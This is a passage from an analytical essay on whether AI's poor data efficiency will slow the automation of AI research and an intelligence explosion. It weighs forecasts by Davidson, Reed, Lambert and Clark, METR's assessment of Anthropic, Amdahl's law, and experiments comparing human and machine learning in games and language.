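Knoche therefore rejects Byrnes's guess that a gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system. He thinks training one would take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best consumer card can provide. But Knoche is extrapolating from known methods, while Byrnes's guess is about a method nobody has found, so Knoche's survey can weaken the case that such a method exists but can't rule it out.

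If training stays expensive, governments could influence who builds advanced AI by controlling access to chips. Knoche is less sure they could control who runs a finished model, which might fit on a home computer. He also doesn't expect automation to depend on better data efficiency. Even if AI always needs 100 times as much data as people do, a company can train a model once and run many copies, each for less than the salary of the worker it replaces.

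## The view that research can be automated before the gap is closed

Patel accepts that inefficient learning can be profitable. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who must read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would fund that education, because the person would not finish in time to be useful and could work on only one project at a time. A company that trains a model this way can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If teaching a model one skill costs $100 million and customers use the skill a billion times, the teaching adds ten cents to each use, which is the most a cheaper method could save.

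The cost argument holds for tasks that many customers share and that a company can identify in advance. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, also involve problems very different from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Research involves both kinds of work. Thousands of projects need the same debugging and data cleaning, so a developer can spread the cost of teaching a model those tasks. But researchers make a particular discovery only once, so nobody can collect a thousand examples of it beforehand. Patel leaves open whether models that learn inefficiently can still solve the problems that keep them from learning as humans do.

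### From parity to a better learning method

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks AI can probably automate research before the gap is closed. His estimate of the gap's size is close to Patel's. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), he argues that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) sets out the underlying idea. AI systems that do AI research improve the software, better software makes them better researchers, and this feedback might outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

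Davidson starts the explosion at what he calls AI-human parity. A company reaches parity when its AI systems, working without people, would make a year's research progress as fast as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. The systems needn't match people at every task. Davidson expects them to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the researchers, but worse at learning from little data. They would compensate by training on what people have already made, including millions of posts about today's methods, billions of lines of code, and many practice environments (simulated tasks with built-in scoring).

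Some parts of research leave little data, and Davidson expects people to keep doing those parts for a while. He thinks AI systems without human colleagues would manage by testing constantly and deliberating at great length, which would slow them down but not cancel their other advantages. He guesses that at parity, people and AI together might supply ten times as much mental work as people alone. If mental work accounts for about half of research progress and computation for the rest, software progress would speed up by a factor of the square root of ten, or about three. He estimates that AI progress overall would be about twice as fast, and he calls all these numbers very rough.

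The AI researchers would then look for a learning method that needs less data. They could improve training from scratch, though Davidson is unsure this can match human data efficiency, because it isn't clear how much the data efficiency of training has improved so far. They could have models generate synthetic training data from a small amount of real data. They could extend in-context learning, which he thinks would require models to store their intermediate thoughts as internal numerical states, often called neuralese, instead of words. If all of these methods fell short, they could run a large parallel search for a new approach.

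Davidson expects some combination to work, partly because people prove that efficient learning is possible. But human researchers have had this proof all along without finding the method. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research centre GovAI, doubts that automated researchers would do better. He told Transformer, for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weaker at inventing new approaches.

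### What carries over from chess to Go

If AI researchers did find an efficient learning method by experimenting on digital tasks, it might fail on other kinds of tasks. Trained networks often do badly on tasks unlike those they trained on. Davidson replies that this objection confuses a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go because its parameters hold knowledge about chess, but developers can apply the same learning method to Go and get a new network that plays it well.

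DeepMind's AlphaZero learned different games by the same process of self-play but needed a separate network for each. Davidson also cites the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers developed it for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control, although a transformer trained on text can't label pictures.

The distinction is sound, so poor generalisation by today's networks is weak evidence against a future learning method. But the two games both have exact rules, so AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed without outside data, and both end in a result that a program can determine from the board. A method that relies on these conditions may transfer only to fields that also meet them, and choosing a research question doesn't meet them. Davidson's examples are also famous because they transferred, so they are a poor guide to how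 often new methods transfer.

Davidson proposes to test for transfer directly. Developers would design a method on coding and mathematics problems, check whether it can also learn World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and outdated government IT systems, and keep revising it until it can. Davidson says that human learning turned out to work for string theory even though it was never tested this way as it evolved. The plan is reasonable for tasks that a program can score. For open-ended research, developers would first need a trustworthy score to judge whether the method had transferred.

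### New techniques without textbooks

Davidson concedes that the AI researchers would make some of their own knowledge obsolete. They would have reached parity with the help of an enormous human literature on current methods, but if they then invented something as important as the transformer, there would be no literature on it.

AI systems that invent a technique could write a paper about it and add it to the next model's training data, but Davidson doesn't think a handful of papers would be enough. A current model learns about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different settings. Discovering something is also easier than understanding it well. He points out that physicists understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917. AI systems might therefore match people at using existing techniques but do worse than people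 with techniques the systems invent themselves.

Davidson calls the extra effort needed to make up for this a "paradigm tax". A company could have its AI systems write a large and varied collection of examples, although models often learn less from such data than from human work. It could instead avoid that effort by sticking to familiar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ideas. Either choice slows progress. Davidson expects the problem to disappear once models can learn a new technique from about as little material as people can.

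A reader who replied to the essay in Forethought's newsletter doubted that the explosion would get that far. The reader argued that researchers in a fast-moving field have to keep updating their judgement from the few results available, which takes efficient learning. An accelerating explosion may then be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people. If the reader is right, the explosion can't produce the efficient method, because it wouldn't start without one. Davidson's argument depends on large numbers of fast, well-read systems making up for slow learning, at least for a while, and nobody has shown that they can do so at the edge of a field.

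### Data better than the best human work

Davidson also expects a slowdown when training data reach the standard of the best human work. So far developers have brought their data closer to that standard by filtering out poor text, paying experts for demonstrations, and having models rebuild software that people have already written. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training.

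To go further, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they had seen. A model could think about a problem for a long time and produce a better answer than it normally would. The next model could then be trained on that answer and learn to produce answers that good in less time. Davidson thinks this can work because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Human experts already write tasks that they couldn't do themselves. But building good data this way is harder than collecting it from experts, and it uses scarce computation.

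Developers still depend heavily on people for this work. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. McIntyre told Transformer that designing this kind takes specialists in attacking AI systems, and that the supply of good ones is limited. He said that trying to go too fast would "just produce slop".

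This concession weakens another part of Davidson's argument. He says that an explosion wouldn't need ever more data, because software progress lets models reach the same capabilities with less data and computation. But he also says that much of the measured progress may come from better data. If so, his forecasts assume that a trend human experts helped to drive will continue after they can no longer contribute to it. His one piece of counter-evidence is that data in many areas are already close to the best human standard. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect of better data is probably small.

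### Whether the handicap stays the same

Davidson expects progress to accelerate anyway, because he thinks each of these problems would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. In his example, AI takes 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If a bottleneck makes each step 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step is still much shorter than the first.

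The proportions don't have to be exactly equal. In Davidson's example, the first step originally takes four times as long as the second, so the second stays shorter unless its handicap is at least four times the first's. When the original steps are closer in length, a much smaller difference in handicap is enough to stop the acceleration. Only the top row of the table uses Davidson's numbers.

| Steps without a bottleneck (months) | Handicap on each step | Steps with the bottleneck (months) | Still accelerating? |
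|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 1 | 1.5×, then 1.5× | 6, then 1.5 | Yes |
| 4, then 1 | 1.5×, then 3× | 6, then 3 | Yes |
| 4, then 3.2 | 1.5×, then 1.5× | 6, then 4.8 | Yes |
| 4, then 3.2 | 1.5×, then 2× | 6, then 6.4 | No |

The handicap could well grow. Davidson expects human experts to keep helping with demonstrations and tests until fairly deep into the explosion, so the later steps would happen without their help. The earliest new techniques will probably also resemble existing ones, so the human literature would stay useful for a time. But the handicap would shrink as models became more data-efficient, and Davidson thinks AI will eventually learn new techniques much better than people do, with thousands of copies practising in parallel.

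He also considers that data may have been getting steadily harder to improve as they approach the best human standard. The current trend would then already include the slowdown, and progress could speed up once the data had passed that standard. He thinks a sudden change at that point is more likely. He would be surprised if the slowdowns made the explosion take more than twice as long, but neither this estimate nor the rest of his reasoning is based on measurements. His conclusion is most secure if progress would have accelerated strongly without the slowdowns.

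Davidson takes limits on computation more seriously. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he called them one of the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion. Some improvements have their full effect only in models trained with more computation and data, and the stock of chips hardly grows during the explosion. In his models, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If holding training computation constant halved the pace of software progress, r would also halve, which Davidson says could very plausibly block the explosion.

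He counts this as a shortage of computation, not of data, but the two may be hard to separate. If Knoche is right that developers mostly have to use more computation to become more data-efficient, then AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find a data-efficient method but not have enough computation to use it.

### Three hundred years of experience

After the explosion, an efficient learner would still need examples of the jobs it was to do. Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras. In four months, he says, they would supply 300 years of experience in that job. The exact figure is 333 years, which at 40 hours a week is nearly 700,000 hours, or about eight 40-year careers.

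That is plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but it might be far too little for a model that learns like today's, since it is only about a tenth of the time that Waymo's cars had spent driving themselves. The recordings would also come in four-month pieces, so none would show a two-year project from beginning to end.

Davidson worries more that companies will refuse to share what gives them an edge over competitors. He expects many to agree to share it if the AI that learns from their data works only for them, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion. Reed expects it to take longer. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described the job aloud, the first round of data wouldn't work, and that delays like this would add up to several years.

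### Reaching parity in the first place

Davidson's argument starts at parity, and he says he hasn't focused on how to get there. He accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay it. Developers have plenty of code but much less data that demonstrate good research judgement, and the gains from reinforcement learning still seem to transfer only to a limited extent. If that continues, Davidson thinks developers may have to build training data for most parts of AI research, by recording researchers' screens or writing scored tasks for each activity. Reed adds that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Accepting that data could delay parity is a large concession, because any efficient method that automated researchers discover would come too late to help automate research.

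In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement. He put the chance for 2027 at 30%.

Clark thinks AI research is more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Occasionally someone has an idea as important as the transformer. The rest of the time, researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. They also run many variations of earlier experiments. He thinks AI can already automate much of this engineering, perhaps all of it, and could therefore improve itself without being very creative, though more slowly than if it were.

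Much of his evidence comes from benchmarks. In one Anthropic test, a model has to make the training code for a small language model run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Agents did less well at fine-tuning small open models, scoring 25% to 28% on a test where versions made by human teams scored 51%.

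Both tests have results that a program can check, so they support Clark's claim about engineering better than his forecast for research as a whole. Clark says it isn't clear how much of research AI can automate. He puts the higher probability on 2028 because he thinks research needs some creativity, and he had seen only preliminary signs of it, mainly in mathematics and computer science. If the forecast fails, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent a fix.

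The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had met its goal of building a research intern. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a later update, OpenAI said that people were still central to AI development.

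Fortune (2026) reports that the system planned for March 2028 would be able to set its own research questions, while OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. The system could therefore meet OpenAI's target without fulfilling Clark's forecast if it proposed questions and people chose which to pursue.

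## The view that success on checkable tasks does not extend to open-ended research

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that rapid gains on checkable work will lead to explosive progress across the field. Part of their evidence is the experiment in which experts rejected both of the agents' papers. They also argue that obstacles tend to go unnoticed until they hold up progress. For example, few people foresaw how much developers would depend on good practice environments or on new power supplies for data centres. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they already had a well-known position in this debate before the experiment, and they recruited some collaborators who don't share it.

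### Training for the test

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Tülu 3, argues in *State of play of AI progress*, an April 2025 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that fast-rising test scores warrant caution because developers treat popular tests as training goals. "AI researchers solve domains when we focus on them, not really by accident," he writes. Leading models may score 0% to 5% on a hard new test when it appears, and newer models soon pass 20%. Developers can't honestly train on the test questions, but they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that look practically identical.

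Lambert accepts that training a model on one task sometimes improves it on another, but says this is hard to track. While building Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that gave the team nothing to improve step by step. Outsiders have even more trouble tracing such effects because they can't see what a company's model trained on. A model that gets better at law may have generalised from mathematics or trained on thousands of legal exercises.

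AI may lag in some fields only because developers haven't tried hard to improve it there yet. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, an online essay, argues that companies are concentrating on automating AI research and have little reason to work on other skills, except to make or raise money. Those skills could improve quickly once companies turn to them. But neglect can't explain slow progress in AI research, because according to the essay, developers are already pushing hard on it all the time.

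A clear test of success also doesn't guarantee fast progress. A program can easily check whether a model has ordered the right item or submitted a tax return. Yet models had learned to use a computer much more slowly than they had learned to code or do mathematics, according to *the next paradigm*, an essay on Patel's website. The supply of examples to learn from probably matters too.

### The Goodhart argument

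In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI companies have no such supply for most of what people do. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed imagines a company that has automated AI research and leaves its AI researchers to improve their successors inside a data centre, cut off from the economy. He thinks the successors' test scores would keep rising but their skills wouldn't hold up outside. Because his subject is superintelligence in every field, he grants the automation of AI research, which Kapoor and Narayanan doubt. Much of his argument still applies to research itself.

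Reed starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He says a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam yet be nowhere near able to practise law, and still lose at noughts and crosses. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, says one engineer spends a week on each, fixing a single fault observed in a leading model. Reed reasons that if this training carried over to a wide range of other tasks, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. Davidson replies, in his essay for Forethought, that learning methods carry over to new tasks even when the skills of trained models don't.

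Reed next claims that companies lack the data for this practice. Programming is done in text, so a public code archive contains the work itself, whereas for most jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Claude can write persuasively about the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to code as well as they do today would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He says most tasks are in that position now. Davidson replies that companies could record people at work and have enough data within months.

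Reed argues that no improvement in data efficiency helps if there is no relevant data to learn from. Like Patel, he attributes most of the recent gains to better data rather than better learning methods. Davidson expects automated researchers to find a learning method that needs no more data than a person does.

Finally, Reed argues that simulated practice can't replace the missing data, because AI researchers can't tell whether a simulation teaches a skill unless they can already recognise success at it. Even in software, he reports, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test built from real coding problems. Business is harder still, because nobody knows what customers will prefer until they choose. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning alone, but within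 five minutes of play his plans no longer predict anything. Davidson replies that AI systems can still build useful practice, because checking an answer is easier than finding it.

The premise about data efficiency is the weakest. A company that has no data on a job today may still be able to get some. New employees also start without experience of the job, and they learn it from colleagues and from their own mistakes. Reed anticipates this reply and asks how, without a varied set of real problems to test on, AI researchers could tell that they had found a method that learns this well. His claim about data efficiency therefore depends on his claim about judging success. Davidson's main disagreement with Reed is about this test. He thinks a wide range of digital tasks and a few real ones would be varied enough.

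Data is also less scarce for AI research than for most jobs, because AI companies do this research themselves. Davidson points out that they can study where a model goes wrong and write demonstrations or tests to correct it. Reed makes an exception for coding on similar grounds, since a company such as Anthropic is its own customer.

Judging success is still difficult. A recording shows which experiment a researcher chose, but not whether another would have been better. A reader who replied to Lambert's 2025 essay suggested rewarding models for ideas that improve performance, at least in small experiments. This would make some choices checkable afterwards, though an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Davidson accepts that poor transfer from reinforcement learning could delay automation, so his disagreement with the sceptics about research itself is mainly about how far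 that training will transfer.

### How much the slow part matters

If AI speeds up only the checkable part of research, the overall gain depends on how much work is left. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the result:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 for coding and running experiments and 20 for deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding and experiments 100 times faster, they take 0.8 days, and the whole project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. If AI makes only half of the work 100 times faster, the project takes 50.5 days, which is about twice as fast.

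| Share of work accelerated | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | If it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Kapoor and Narayanan use the law to argue that speeding up some parts of the work even a hundredfold would make little difference overall if many bottlenecks remained. The overall gain depends heavily on the share of the work that is sped up. If 80% of the work is already a hundred times faster, extending that speed-up to 95% helps far more than cutting the time for the original 80% to zero.

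Critiques such as *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* use the same law against *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which coding agents develop into research agents. The forecast behind the scenario is that research will go 5 times faster once AI can do all the engineering, and 25 times faster once it surpasses human researchers. By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speed-up is possible only if AI accelerates at least 96% of the work. In the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant replies that the scenario's AI researcher has to beat people at every part of the job, including whichever part would otherwise be the bottleneck. Such a system would leave no slow human part, so the objection becomes a doubt about whether anyone can build it soon.

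The formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But if experiments take little effort, a team might test fifty ideas instead of spending a week choosing the best one. It would then need less judgement for each result and could go faster than the formula predicts, provided it had enough chips for the extra experiments. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, Clark accepts that the objection from Amdahl's law may be right, but he expects people to improve the quality of the work that AI can't yet fully do. The formula leaves out such improvements because it measures only time.

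A hundred agents may also give much less than a hundredfold speed-up, even on work they can do without help. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Lambert says that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly says that a second copy of the same paper adds no value.

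### What Lambert now accepts

Lambert has changed his mind about how much AI will automate, but much less about research judgement. In January 2025 he was hopeful enough to publish *Why reasoning models will generalize* in his newsletter. By April he expected the reinforcement learning then in use to keep improving search and coding, but he would have been shocked if it led models to learn entirely new kinds of problems. In March 2026 he expected AI to automate basic model research, including choosing network designs and running minor experiments.

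Lambert still doubted that agents could balance many goals at once, as he thinks the best researchers do. An agent can lower a single measure of loss, but a general model has to improve on some tasks without getting worse at others. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of training after pretraining is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, which automated the search for network designs and settings but never changed his job.

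In *Where I stand on RSI* (September 2026), Lambert accepted that designing and testing experiments could soon go ten times faster, but he did not accept the same for forming hypotheses or building intuition. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If designing and testing experiments took up 80% of research time, research as a whole would go 3.6 times faster. Lambert says fundamental breakthroughs requiring imagination would change his mind, and he is very unsure whether AI companies have already made some in private.

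People who share much of Lambert's view of current methods still disagree about how soon AI will make researchers much more productive. Lambert writes that he agreed with most of the technical claims three researchers made in an interview, including that today's methods solve problems people know how to state but don't generalise well to harder, unfamiliar ones. According to a summary he had GPT-6 Astra write, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill expected it to take five to ten years, because researchers would still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next.

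Recent evidence from inside Anthropic fits a forecast of fast progress on checkable work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws on internal data and staff interviews. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR warns that its index uses easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

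Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics attribute the progress to Anthropic's growing spending on computation. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic employees estimated that using the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considers these estimates very weak evidence. Large personal gains are compatible with a much smaller gain for the company, because speeding up half of the work twelvefold would speed up the whole by only about 1.8 times.

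In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

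## Experiments that put people and machines in front of new tasks

If people learn quickly mainly because of what they already know, they should learn more slowly when that knowledge doesn't help, and machines should learn faster when they start with similar knowledge. Researchers have tested both predictions with video games, because they can change how a game looks without changing what the player has to do.

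### Taking familiar cues away from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues used a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They made several versions that each disrupted some of the player's usual expectations but kept the same shortest route to the door. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, gave them up to 30 minutes to finish, and told them nothing about the goal.

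| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unfamiliar sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures hide which surfaces are solid | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Surfaces are hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
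| Dummy blocks hide where the plain-block objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

The most valuable knowledge was very general. People coped fairly well without knowing what the objects were, although it did change how they played. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so in this version. People did much worse when they couldn't tell objects from scenery, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. Infants have a rough notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity by three to five months, but they can't recognise individual objects quickly until they are about 18 months or older. The early knowledge may have evolved, or infants may learn it very fast.

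The last version was probably harder than the 20-minute average suggests, because many players gave up before finishing. The researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to encourage people to continue. Many of those who commented said they could finish only by memorising the game.

Comparing people with a machine on a smaller game suggests roughly how much of people's advantage comes from the cues. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the game, or 6,500 after the researchers redrew it with unfamiliar textures. A reinforcement learning program that also received a reward for curiosity needed about 4 million for either version. Redrawing the game therefore cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If hiding every cue had slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, they would still have needed about 120 times fewer actions than the program.

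The players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals, so their remaining advantage doesn't measure better learning. The program also had a little prior knowledge. It took nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to a network design that treats similar parts of an image in similar ways.

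Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving human assumptions to a machine

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built a program called EMPA that starts with some of the assumptions people bring to a game. It assumes that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, that they affect each other only on contact, and that some chase or avoid others. It receives a list of the objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to detect them in images.

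EMPA learns a game by finding the description of its rules, written in a small programming language, that best predicts what it has observed. A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. About 125 perfectly informative yes-or-no observations could single out one of them. People typically make several hundred moves while learning such a game. To get informative observations, EMPA brings together kinds of object whose contact it hasn't yet observed. It plans how to win by using its best description as a simulator.

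The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people playing each. Everyone saw plain blocks in randomly assigned colours, so the objects' appearance gave no clue to what they did. The measure of efficiency was

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who completes four of five levels in 800 steps therefore scores 0.8 × 0.005, or 0.004. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. A standard deep reinforcement learning program, which started without such assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, players push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while the standard program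 needed 250,000 steps for the first two and hadn't solved the other three after a million.

With suitable assumptions, a machine can learn games like these at close to human speed. But EMPA is not a neural network, and the games are written in the same language it uses for its guesses. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in a world that matches the program's assumptions less closely, and whether a machine could learn such assumptions from experience.

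The result isn't clear evidence that prior knowledge matters more than a better method of learning. When the researchers replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with mostly random moves, it failed badly on games that require many steps before the first reward. EMPA's assumptions determined which observations to seek, but it also needed a procedure for seeking them.

### Practising inside a learned model

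Other programs learn a world model with a neural network instead of starting with a language for describing games. The model saves real experience because the program can practise inside it:

1. The program plays the real game for a while and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it received.
2. It trains the model to compress each screen into a short list of numbers and to predict the next state and reward after a given action.
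3. It starts from a stored situation and tries out sequences of actions inside the model.
4. It updates its policy, the part that chooses actions, to favour those with better predicted results.
5. It returns to the real game with the new policy, and uses what happens there to correct the model.

The last step matters because small prediction errors accumulate over a long imagined sequence. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that even 15 imagined steps, the number used by a rival program, may be too many. The paper's program searches among possible actions inside its model, takes the most promising one, and trains its policy to make similar choices without the search. It also uses its latest model to learn more from old experience. Early in training, when the model is still poor, the program relies more on rewards from the real game.

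They tested it on 26 Atari games, allowing 100,000 steps of real experience for each, or about two hours of play. To compare games with different scoring systems, they set random play at 0 and a human player at 1:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
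| Qbert | 163.9 | 13,455 | 16,058 | 1.2 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.001 |

The program averaged 2.43, but Breakout and Demon Attack account for over 40% of that. The median of 1.29 is a better guide to a typical game, and the program beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games. It failed almost completely on Private Eye, where rewards are separated by long stretches of exploration, which fits the results from Dubey and colleagues. A program starting from scratch has to find a reward before its model can predict one, and it can't guess what is worth investigating as a person can.

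The Dreamer programs apply the same idea to Minecraft, a game in which reaching a diamond takes a long series of actions. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner and colleagues reported that their program was the first to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a specially arranged curriculum. Every copy they trained found one within 100 million steps. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, but that figure doesn't include the time they spent learning the game.

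Dreamer 4 learned without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner and two colleagues trained a model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and let the program practise inside it. Dreamer 4 was the first program to obtain diamonds by learning from recordings alone, and it clearly outperformed an earlier OpenAI program that had used 100 times as much data. It also did better than versions that only imitated the recordings, so the practice helped. But the people in the recordings already knew how to play, which spared the program most of the exploration a beginner has to do.

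Byrnes would still count the imagined practice. In simulated robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 generates 32 imagined states before choosing each action, or 3.2 million over 100,000 decisions. The experiments don't show whether people practise in their heads on a similar scale.

### Language from a childhood's worth of words

Games leave out language, where the ratios between human and machine data are largest. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter in their first 13 years, or 10 million in a harder track. Entrants can use any model and process the text however they like. The organisers then run each entry on a secret test.

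Arranging the text from simple to difficult generally didn't help, but a different kind of curriculum did in one 2024 entry. Suchir Salhan and his collaborators trained models to fill in missing words, starting with nouns and verbs and gradually adding other parts of speech, which improved performance in several languages. GPT-BERT, which won both tracks that year, combined filling in missing words with predicting the next one. Both successes came from changing what the model had to predict, which modestly supports Marblestone's idea that the goals of learning matter.

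One 2023 winner recombined sentences from the permitted text to create more examples, though a similar attempt the following year was less successful. The competition limits the number of words but not the amount of computation, so an entry can compensate for a small text by using more computation to process it.

In 2024 the organisers added a track that paired text with images, and no entry in it beat their baseline models. This is weak evidence against the idea that sight explains children's efficiency, because captioned pictures are a poor imitation of a child's experience. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) presents a theory by Caroline Rowland and colleagues that children learn fast because they act. They point at things that interest them, crawl towards new toys and put objects in their mouths, so they see, touch and hear about things at the same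 time, often things they have just chosen to investigate. The institute calculates that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn a language, but that figure doesn't show how much of the gap between children and models active exploration would close.

The competition ranks models against each other, so even a winning entry may perform far worse than a 13-year-old. A direct comparison requires people and machines to take the same test.

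### Unfamiliar games for people and models

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark by the ARC Prize Foundation, is such a test. It has 135 original games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including clicking on a cell and undoing the last move. The player is not told the rules or the goal. The games use ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals, but no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Players can therefore still use the general knowledge that helped Dubey's players most, but not much of what people learn from their culture.

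Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. So when the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The foundation scores efficiency by counting moves. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses a middle performer, such as the third best of five, as the human baseline. A model's score for a level it completes is

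level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

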